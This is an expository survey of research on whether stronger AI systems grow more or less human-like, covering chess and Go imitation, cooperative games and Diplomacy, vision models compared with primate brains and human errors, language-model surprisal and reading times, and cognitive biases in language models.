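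Allie, the program described in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, predicts the next move in a chess game from the list of moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word in a text. It also predicts how long a person would think, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with people's actual thinking times. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player resigned, and in only 0.1% of the others.

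*Chessformer* introduces Maia-3 and compares it with earlier programs on the same 884,049 positions, all from fast "blitz" games.

| Program | Moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Maia-2 is barely ahead of Maia here, perhaps because it was trained on slower games than these. GPT-3.5's result is more surprising, because OpenAI built it as a general language model, not to play chess, yet it matched people's moves more often than either of the first two Maia models. It was probably trained on many published games, so it too had learned by imitation.

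*Chessformer* also reports that Leela gained more than 100 Elo points from a network with the same design as Maia-3, and concludes that human compatibility and performance need not be opposing goals. This is true of the design, which can improve either property. But Maia-3 learned from people's games and the Leela network learned from Leela's own, so they are different players, and the result does not show that a single program has both properties.

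Imitating human players may not always require a large network. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) encoded textbook advice such as "control the centre" and "castle early", and used simpler machine learning to predict intermediate players' moves. They claim to predict moves better than Maia, but they studied only openings, most of which McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out of their own tests of Maia.

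### Search that stays close to human play

Jacob and colleagues found a way to add search without losing the resemblance to people. Their method, KL-regularised search, starts from the probabilities that an imitation network gives to each move and adjusts them according to how good the moves are. In its simplest form, it chooses each move with a probability proportional to

(human probability) × exp(value / λ).

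The value is the move's expected result as estimated by the search, and λ sets how closely the program follows human play. A very large λ leaves the human probabilities almost unchanged, while a λ near zero makes the program play the move with the highest value nearly every time.

In the earlier three-move example, people chose A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the moves won 50%, 55% and 70% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the calculation is:

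| Move | Human probability × exp(value / λ) | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 × e^5 = 89.0 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 × e^5.5 = 73.4 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 × e^7 = 109.7 | 0.40 |

Each value in the last column is a product divided by the total of the products, 272.1. The program now wins 0.33 × 50% + 0.27 × 55% + 0.40 × 70%, or 59.4% of the time before rounding, compared with 53.5% for the perfect mimic.

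The formula isn't arbitrary. It gives the probabilities that maximise

win rate − λ × KL divergence from human play.

With λ = 0.1, the adjusted program scores about 0.56 on this measure. The mimic scores 0.535, with no penalty for divergence. A program that always plays C scores only 0.47 because its divergence is large.

Strength and human-likeness still conflict in this example. The adjusted program agrees with a randomly chosen person 32% of the time, compared with 46% for the mimic. The conflict is unavoidable here because the adjusted program starts from exactly the right human probabilities, so any change to them makes it a worse imitation.

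A real imitation network only estimates what people will do, and some of its errors come from misjudging the chess position. Suppose it gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, but A loses a piece three moves later. Strong players usually notice this and play B. If the search finds that the moves win 30%, 55% and 50% of the time, the formula with λ = 0.1 changes the probabilities to 0.08, 0.80 and 0.12. The program now plays better and also predicts strong players better, because the search found what those players found by calculating.

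Jacob and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In chess and Go they used AlphaGo's kind of tree search, which makes approximately the same trade-off, with the constant c in its formula acting as λ. With 50 simulations per move and the best value of c they tried, accuracy in predicting moves rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for chess players rated around 1100, from 53.2% to 54.3% for those rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. Many settings improved both accuracy and strength, and some won more than 90% of games against the same network without search.

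With a low c, the search gave too little weight to the human probabilities, and accuracy for the 1100-rated players fell to 47.4%. This probably explains why search had harmed the original Maia, since McIlroy-Young and colleagues had used a standard engine's settings. The conflict they found holds for those settings but not for search in general.

Jacob and colleagues tested strength only against other programs, but Allie's developers tested it in 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Against opponents rated around 2500, Allie without search performed like a player rated 2136. With 50 simulations on every move, it performed at 2318. A third version also averaged 50 simulations per move but used more in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer, and it performed at 2528.

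The third version was almost 400 rating points stronger than the first against these opponents, although search raised Allie's overall move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A few better moves greatly improved results but barely changed accuracy, as happens when a careful cheat uses an engine once a game. Move-matching accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether an imitator is as strong as the people it imitates.

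Search appears to matter most for imitating the very best players. *Matilda* trains a small network to adjust the probabilities of Maia-3's sixteen most probable moves, using Stockfish's evaluation of each. This raised accuracy in blitz games from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000, but made little difference for those rated between 2500 and 2800. The improvement was especially large where Maia-3's most probable move had a tactical flaw and the human player avoided it.

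The paper takes this as evidence that elite players calculate rather than just remember engine moves. That is plausible, but the same players study with engines, so memory may explain part of the gain. Undetected cheating would also make people look more like Stockfish. The author removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts supplied between 76% and 98% of the raw data above 3000, so without this step the test would mostly have measured how well the program imitated other programs. Only 105 players above 3000 remained in the test.

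A human-like program can also be useful in a team. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired Maia with a Leela network of about the same strength and trained a third program to choose between their moves when they disagreed. Against Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 points a game, Leela alone 0.35, and the team 0.54. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, the team did no better than Leela alone. The benefit may come from the partners' differences rather than Maia's human-likeness, since two equally strong engines with different weaknesses could presumably help each other too.

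### Overcooked

In chess and Go, one player's gain is the other's loss. A program that plays perfectly will get at least a certain result against any opponent, and an opponent's mistakes can only help it, so it doesn't need to know how people play. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players. There may also be several good ways to play, each of which works only if both partners use it. A program that practises with copies of itself will settle on one, but people may have settled on another.

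In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether learning about humans helps AI systems coordinate with them, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same score. The cooks have to divide up the work and keep out of each other's way.

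Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a network that imitated people. The researchers then trained a new program to score as highly as possible with another imitation network as its partner, so it learned to respond to human-like play rather than to imitate it. In games with real people, the new program did better than the self-play programs.

A later experiment showed that a program doesn't need human data to work with people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained many self-play programs from different random starting points and kept copies from early in training, when the programs were still clumsy. They then trained a final program to cooperate with the whole collection. This program scored higher with people than one trained with an imitation of a person, and people preferred it as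 a partner.

This final program had never seen human play, but it had practised with partners of many styles and abilities. It could therefore cope with a person who was slow or took an unexpected route. The imitation network in such experiments learns from fairly few human games, so the result may also mean that varied artificial partners are better than a poor model of people.

In *Cross-Environment Cooperation Enables Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners, training programs by self-play across an enormous number of automatically generated layouts. These programs worked with people better than those trained by competing methods. A habit that depends on one kitchen's floor plan is useless in the next, so the programs had to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of a partner's way. Self-play can therefore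 be good preparation for working with people, and the problem in 2019 was using it in a single kitchen with a single kind of partner.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can use a limited supply of tokens to give hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. Good players infer more from a hint than its literal content. If your partner points out a single red card, you may infer that you should play it.

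Two programs that train together can develop a private code in which "red" means "play your oldest card" and "blue" means "discard it". The code may be very efficient, but no stranger could guess it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, each earns 1 point for any of the first nine levers or 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they earn nothing.

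Programs trained together through self-play choose one of the first nine levers and earn 1. But two programs trained separately pick the same one only about one time in nine, so they earn about 0.11 on average. Other-Play randomly relabels the nine equivalent levers for one of the players during training. Agreeing on "lever four" no longer works, because lever four for one player may be lever seven for the other. The tenth lever is the only one that both players can always identify, so the programs learn to choose it and earn 0.9 even with a partner they did not train with.

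In Hanabi, Other-Play relabels the colours in the same way, which prevents codes that give "red" and "blue" different meanings. In a test with 20 people, the Other-Play program averaged about 16 points and a self-play program about 9, although both scored about 24 with copies of themselves. Other-Play used no human data and only excluded conventions that a stranger could not work out.

People can dislike an AI partner even when the team scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Ho Chit Siu and colleagues had 29 people play with an Other-Play program and with one that followed hand-written rules. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based program. Whether this counts against the Other-Play program's capability depends on the goal. The preference doesn't matter if the goal is only to score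 points, but people who can choose their teammates may avoid a program they dislike.

Jacob and colleagues also applied KL-regularised search to Hanabi, starting from a network that imitated players on a website. The first row below is that network without search, and the last is search that ignores how people play. The scores are for two copies of the program playing together.

| Program | Human moves matched | Average score |
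|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6% | 8.8 |
| Search, λ = 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Search, λ = 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| Search, λ = 0 | 25.3% | 20.2 |

Search with λ = 0.5 was better than search with λ = 0 on both measures, probably because each program's search assumed that its partner would play like the imitation network. With λ = 0, both programs played so differently from the network that this assumption was badly wrong. With λ = 0.5, they stayed close enough to human play to predict each other fairly well, while still avoiding the network's worst mistakes. Human play was useful even though no human was playing, because it gave both programs the same basis for predicting their partner.

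*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), by Hu and colleagues, describes a Hanabi program that used the method both to model human players and to respond to them. When paired with people of varied ability it had not played with before, the program did better than human experts did with the same kind of partners.

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), by Tin Dizdarević and colleagues, provides programs that imitate human players for testing new methods. This makes results easier to compare. But the tests measure cooperation with a model of people, and unlike Siu's participants, the programs can't report that they found a teammate confusing.

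### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. A player can rarely advance without another's support, so everyone has to form alliances and decide when to break them. Players negotiate in private between turns, except in the "no-press" version, where they cannot talk and have to infer one another's intentions from the orders.

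In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained a program entirely by self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player, zero-sum version of the game. In the seven-player game, it did poorly among programs that had learned from people, because the way of playing it had learned among its own copies did not work among players with human habits. Jacob and colleagues found that the program predicted only 29.1% of human players' orders.

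Jacob and colleagues tested their search by entering one copy of each program in games against six copies of a network that imitates human players. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. Search without regularisation scored 46.5%. With λ = 0.001, their program scored 52.7% and was also better at predicting human orders. With λ = 0.1, it scored 21.1% and predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network did. A little human-likeness therefore made the program stronger, but a lot made it weaker than search without regularisation. The program had a similar advantage in a mixed group of earlier programs, not all of which were human-like.

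*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) reports a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Two versions of the program Diplodocus scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. Both had learned by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play.

Cicero, a program from the technology company Meta, was the first to do well in the full game with negotiation. The Meta team describes it in *Human-Level Play in the Game of Diplomacy by Combining Language Models with Strategic Reasoning* (2022). On each turn, it works roughly as follows:

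1. A network trained on human games predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A form of KL-regularised search improves these predictions by considering what would benefit each player.
3. Cicero chooses orders that do well against the predicted ones.
4. A language model writes messages that fit the planned orders, and filters remove messages that make no sense or would give too much away.

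Cicero's search step is necessary because pure imitation is easy to exploit. In human games, a player who receives a message thanking them for agreeing to leave Paris has usually agreed to leave Paris. A network that has learned this pattern may leave Paris whenever someone sends the message, even if it never made that agreement. The search also evaluates whether leaving would be in Cicero's interest.

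Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The team found no in-game messages suggesting that an opponent thought it was a program. This is only weak evidence that Cicero was indistinguishable from a person. The players weren't looking for a machine, so, like the psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, they had no reason to ask questions that would expose one. They also had only five minutes to negotiate each turn.

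It is also unclear how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues studied about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed its opponents, but it was worse than they were at deception and persuasion. Its success may therefore have depended more on predicting what people would do than on talking like a person.

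Alexander Duffy and colleagues showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) that general language models can play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. But the models played against one another, so the games do not show how well such models would predict or persuade people.

### When a model of people is part of capability

These games suggest that behaving like people is different from being able to predict them. Suppose two cooks meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right, and people keep right 90% of the time. Two self-play programs that always keep left will pass each other every time, but each will pass a person only 10% of the time. A perfect mimic, which keeps right 90% of the time, will pass a person with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A program that always keeps right, because people usually do, will pass a person 90% of the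 time.

The best program in this example therefore uses a model of people without copying them exactly. It follows their convention, because cooperation depends on it, but does not reproduce their occasional lapses, which help nobody. Human-likeness is part of its capability only in that it follows the same convention. Carroll's program and Cicero both worked this way, using predictions of human behaviour to choose their own moves.

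For this to happen, the result must depend on what people do, so that even perfect play can't guarantee a good result. Chess doesn't meet this condition. A model of human mistakes might help a program win more quickly, or win games that would otherwise be drawn, but a strong enough program doesn't need one. There must also be more than one good way to play. If everyone could pass only on the right, a self-play program would learn to keep right without any data on people.

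If a program meets the same person in the corridor every day, it could learn which side they prefer, and the person could learn to accommodate it. But a program that has to succeed at the first meeting needs to know the convention in advance, or to have practised with enough different partners to adjust immediately. Strouse's program succeeded with the second approach without any human data, at least in a simple kitchen. This would be much harder in the full game of Diplomacy, because players negotiate in English, which a program is unlikely to invent by practising with copies of itself.

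These conditions are common outside games. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow human drivers' conventions even if self-play would find a faster arrangement. The car needs to allow for other drivers' slow reactions and wandering attention, but it doesn't need to imitate them.

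## Vision and reading models that improved while fitting people less well, from 2021

In Go, a network trained to win matched professionals' moves less often than a network of the same design trained to imitate people. Early results in vision were more encouraging. In 2013 and 2014, neuroscientists found that networks trained only to label photographs developed internal activity much like that in monkeys' brains. They suggested that more accurate networks would model the brain even better. If so, engineers trying only to improve accuracy would also produce more human-like vision, as the second conditional predicts.

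Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, tested this idea on dozens of networks. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Brain-Score is the average of three measures of similarity to primates. Two of them use recordings from macaque monkeys, taken in a visual area called V4 and in the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, which is important for recognising objects. For each of 256 recording sites, the method works roughly as follows:

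1. Show the same pictures to the monkeys and the network, and record how both respond.
2. Using most of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best predicts the site's firing rate.
3. Use this sum to predict the site's responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation with its real responses.

The third measure compares the network's confusions between objects with those of 1,472 people. A network that never confuses two objects can't get a perfect score on it, because people sometimes do.

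ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92 across all the networks, but no significant correlation among networks that were at least 70% accurate. Two of the most accurate networks predicted human behaviour considerably worse than an older network did.

### Counting shared mistakes

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa to measure whether two observers make mistakes on the same pictures. They call the result error consistency:

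κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both label it correctly or both get it wrong. Expected agreement is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent.

If a person labels 80% of pictures correctly and a model labels 90% correctly, then by chance both will be right on 72% (0.8 × 0.9) and both wrong on 2% (0.2 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 74%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means that they always fail on the same pictures. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gives, so if the person calls a bear a dog and the model calls it a bottle, they count as agreeing.

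Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen standard networks with people. κ between networks and people was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. CORnet-S had one of the three best Brain-Scores but made much the same errors as an ordinary network, so a relatively good fit to brain recordings does not guarantee human-like mistakes.

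In a larger study a year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on the same pictures, drawn from 17 sets that included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The people gave 85,120 responses. The best models were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, although people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second and might have done better with more time.

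On the five sets where people were more accurate than the models, more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other twelve, where the models were more accurate than people, the models most robust to the distortions did not make more human-like errors.

This is what we would expect if models become more like people as they approach human ability and then stop. But the formula for κ could produce some of the same pattern by itself. If two observers differ in accuracy, they can't agree on every picture, which limits how high κ can be. The limits for a person who is 80% accurate are:

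| Model's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 80% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 68% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 74% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 98% | 78.8% | 82% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

As a model improves, the highest κ it can reach with humans rises until the model matches human accuracy, then falls. A perfect model has a κ of zero with everyone, since it makes no mistakes to share. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale κ between its theoretical limits to try to make it independent of accuracy, but uses the standard version.

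The limit can't be the whole explanation, because models of similar accuracy can have very different error consistency. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was much more accurate than people but had poor error consistency. CLIP learned from 400 million images with captions, and both its accuracy and its errors were close to people's. Geirhos and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for CLIP's success, such as better labels, but didn't find a complete one.

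Later tests with other pictures also found a gap. In *LAION-C* (2025), κ between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors were more consistent with other people's than with almost any model's, and that the effect of a distortion on accuracy varied more for models than for people.

### The fit to visual cortex

A network could label every picture correctly and still predict every neuron's response perfectly. A decline in fit to brain recordings as accuracy rises would therefore be more informative than a decline in a measure that necessarily conflicts with accuracy.

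Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that as networks' ImageNet accuracy rose, they became worse at predicting how neurons in the IT cortex of monkeys respond to pictures. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys looked at different points in each picture, which let the researchers see what parts made the neurons respond. Training on more images didn't prevent the decline, nor did methods that some researchers consider more like biological learning.

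These recordings cover only 95 neurons and 28 pictures, and they come from brain areas chosen because they respond to faces, which are not an ImageNet category. Linsley and colleagues acknowledge the problem with faces but found the same trend in three other sets of recordings, from neurons that respond to objects. One of their examples suggests stagnation more than decline, since a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

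A second paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), puts the turning point on Brain-Score's IT data at about 70% ImageNet accuracy, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The team also tested several hundred networks on the monkey recordings from 2023. Of these networks, 111 were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 (2023), fitted the IT cortex only as well as a small network from 2019.

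Linsley and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture people and networks use. In a game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts they thought would help someone recognise the object. The researchers then mapped how strongly each pixel affected a network's decision and compared the result with the human maps. The closest match came from a network trained to resist images altered to fool it, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped sharply in more accurate networks. These relied more on backgrounds and even watermarks, which can help to identify a photograph's category but give little information about the object in it.

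Other researchers found that the fit levels off but does not fall. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of data. They fitted curves to the results, where C is the computation used in training, in units of 10^13 operations:

fit to neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

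fit to behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The fit to neurons levels off at 0.48. The fit to behaviour, measured by Brain-Score's test of confusions between objects, approaches a perfect score of 1 very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation (2^(1/0.06)). Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

A curve of this form can level off but can't turn down, so the formula would have hidden a slight decline. The choice of networks may also matter. Gokce and Schrimpf trained theirs under controlled conditions, whereas Linsley and colleagues used networks that many teams had built over a decade, so something other than accuracy that changed over that decade could have caused the decline. Linsley and colleagues looked for such a cause among the more accurate networks, but none of the factors they tested (network size,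 network type and variety of training data) explained the differences in fit.

Both groups agree that greater accuracy no longer brings a better fit to the brain. Whether it still brings more human-like behaviour depends on the test. The confusions made by Gokce and Schrimpf's networks kept becoming more like people's, while the networks in the ClickMe study became less likely to use the same parts of a picture as people.

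Comparing models with neurons through a weighted sum, as Brain-Score does, can't show which of the best models is most human-like. In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), which used scans of human brains, very different models had similar scores, and with a weighted sum the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Some of the apparent levelling-off may therefore reflect the limits of the measure.

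### Ways to restore the fit

Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with a method called the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network during training if the parts of a picture that affect its decision differ from those that people highlighted in ClickMe. The harmonised networks predicted the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the other 135, and the team reports that the method doesn't reduce accuracy. High accuracy and a good fit are therefore compatible, but ordinary training doesn't reward the fit. Even the harmonised networks explained only 50% to 60% of the variation in the neurons' responses.

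Copying the structure of the visual system may also help. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a network whose early layers are a model of V2, an area early in the visual pathway. Compared with similar networks, it was more accurate on distorted pictures and its errors were more like people's.

A much simpler change is to blur the pictures. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the input to a version of CLIP without retraining it. The model's error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which roughly halved the gap between the model and people. The previous record of 0.31 belonged to Imagen, an image generator, and some researchers had suggested that learning to generate images made it more human-like. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64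 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Shrinking the pictures in the same way raised the CLIP model's score to 0.35.

Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that the human eye and brain also lose fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The model had been using detail that people could hardly see. Some of the gain may also come from bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's, since κ can be highest when the two are equal.

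Some of the newest models are more accurate than people and still make human-like errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 models 80 silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Silhouettes were one of the five sets on which people were still ahead in 2021. In the 2026 study, 34 of the models were more accurate than people. Four of those 34, led by Claude Opus 4.6, had as much error consistency with people as people had with each other. The other 30 had less, typically about 78% of that level.

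The paper's title overstates this result. Accuracy and error consistency had a rank correlation of 0.38, so the more accurate models tended to be slightly more human-like, but the relationship was much weaker than in 2021. With only 80 pictures, the scores of individual models are uncertain. A model's human-likeness also varied with the task. The models that grouped colours most like people were often unremarkable at grouping objects.

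### Surprisal and reading times

Language models went through a similar change, and here the turning point is easier to explain. Researchers test them using surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ p(word given context)

If a model reads "She unlocked the door with her" and gives "key" a probability of 1/2, the surprisal of "key" is 1 bit. If it gives "elbow" a probability of 1/1024, the surprisal of "elbow" is 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read a word the more surprising it is. A model with human-like expectations should therefore help to predict where readers slow down. A typical test has three steps:

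1. Record how long people look at each word of a text.
2. Predict these times from simple facts about the words, such as their length and how common they are.
3. Add the model's surprisal for each word, and measure how much the log-likelihood of the reading times improves.

The usual measure of a language model's own accuracy is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the model's average surprisal. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 64 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words.

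*On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models* (2020) found that models with lower perplexity predicted reading times better on all three collections of text it used. The one exception was simple n-gram models, which predict a word from only the few words before it. They fitted reading times about as well as neural networks did, despite having roughly twice the perplexity.

*Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (Kuribayashi et al., 2021) tested, in English and Japanese, the rule that language models with lower perplexity predict human reading times better, and found that it did not hold in Japanese. The paper concludes that making models larger may not be a sensible way to make them human-like. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) then reported that the rule reversed among large models in English, with larger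 models predicting reading times worse.

To find out when this happens, Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, compared models of different sizes at different stages of training. Most predicted reading times best after training on about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then got worse with more training. Models that were too small or trained too briefly also predicted reading times poorly. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 46 years to read two billion words. The comparison is rough, but large models are clearly trained on far more text than any person reads.

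A better model fits reading times worse only if it improves much more on some words than on others. Suppose three words have surprisals of 2, 4 and 12 bits for a typical reader. A model with half those surprisals (1, 2 and 6 bits) would have a much lower perplexity than the reader, but it would predict reading times just as well, because the statistical method would give each bit twice the weight. A model with surprisals of 2, 4 and 2 bits would wrongly predict that the reader would pass quickly over the third word.

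Larger models seem to fit human reading times less well because of rare words. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) examined four families of models on four collections of reading times. The disadvantage of larger models was greatest on the least common words, which they predicted too accurately. Models of every size learned rare words late in training, and larger models learned them better, so the same explanation covers the effects of both size and training. For example, a model trained on thousands of chess articles may predict the word "zugzwang", a position where any move makes things worse, while most readers will pause at it.

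Memory may also be part of the explanation. A language model can use every earlier word in a long passage, while a reader forgets many of them. Oh and Schuler describe earlier work in which models with limited access to previous words predicted reading times better in English and Japanese. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) instead connects the decline in fit with an abrupt change inside the network during training.

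These models learned by predicting what people had written, so a lower perplexity means a closer imitation of writers. They became less like readers because an individual reader doesn't know everything that all those writers knew. Whether the larger models became less human-like depends on which people we compare them with and what those people are doing. Reading times reflect effort and memory as well as expectation, so a large model might still be better than a small one at predicting what people would guess if asked for the next word in a sentence. Post-training can also change a language model's fit to people, but the reversal in reading appears in models that have only learned to predict text.

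### Using information that people don't use

Vision and language models seem to have overtaken people partly by using information that people lack or ignore. Vision models use watermarks and fine texture, and language models use rare words and distant context. This would explain why both kinds of model became more human-like when researchers removed information by blurring the pictures or shortening the model's memory. Early in training, models probably learn mostly the obvious regularities that people also rely on, so accuracy and human-likeness rise together.

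The three reversals vary in strength as evidence against the second conditional. Error consistency is the weakest, because κ must eventually fall as a model approaches perfection, however human its remaining mistakes are. The decline in fit to the IT cortex doesn't have this problem, but it concerns monkeys' neurons more than human behaviour, and in Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled experiment the fit levelled off instead of falling. The reading result is the most convincing, because it appears in several families of models and several collections of text, the measure doesn't force it, and the source of the extra errors is well explained. It is also the narrowest, since it concerns how long people look at words, mainly uncommon ones.

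## Language models in psychology experiments, from 2022

Predicting how long people look at a word is a narrow test of whether a language model resembles them. Psychologists also study how people reason, gamble, bargain and learn from rewards, and researchers can give many of these experiments to a model as text. Early studies tested whether models made well-known human mistakes. Later studies measured how well a model predicts what people did across hundreds of experiments.

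### Mistakes that appeared and then vanished

A colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The answer that comes to mind first is 30 days, which is half of 60. The correct answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles on the last day.

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 problems with traps like this one to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They wrote new versions of well-known problems because the models had probably seen the originals, with solutions, in training. They also tested 455 people, each on a few of the problems. An "intuitive error" is the wrong answer that the trap is meant to produce.

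| | Correct | Intuitive error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The smallest models rarely made the intuitive error, because they didn't understand the questions. GPT-1 answered the bat-and-ball problem with "a lot". Intuitive errors became more common as the models grew, then largely disappeared in ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), calls the newer models "hyperrational".

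GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for the traps more often than people did. Matching the human row of the table would require changing 33% of its answers, compared with 40% for ChatGPT-3.5, 57% for GPT-3-curie and 58% for ChatGPT-4. By this measure, ChatGPT-3.5 was only slightly less human-like than GPT-3-davinci-003, although it solved twelve times as many problems.

It is not clear why the errors vanished. The main cause can't be that ChatGPT usually wrote out its reasoning, though that helps. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer, ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before, and ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%. Size is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by fine-tuning GPT-3-davinci-003 for chat.

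The remaining explanation is the later training, which may simply have exposed ChatGPT to similar problems. After being shown seven solved examples, GPT-3-davinci-003 improved from 12% to 92% on problems like the one about the bats. But exposure to similar problems is a less convincing explanation for the results on a second set of 50 questions, which were more varied and contained false assumptions. A classic example asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 accepted the false assumption in 72% of these questions and people did so in 64%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

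OpenAI had already used human feedback to train GPT-3-davinci-003, so the study does not compare a base model with an assistant. The model's human-like errors show that post-training doesn't always remove such errors.

Newer models still have some human biases. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, published in 2026, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. When judging how common words are, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, the human habit of estimating frequency by how easily examples come to mind. On a logic puzzle that usually reveals confirmation bias in people, the models were more accurate than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian.

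### The mistakes that remain

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems and found that when stronger models answered wrongly, their answers were more likely to be human fallacies. This seems to contradict the history of the bat problem.

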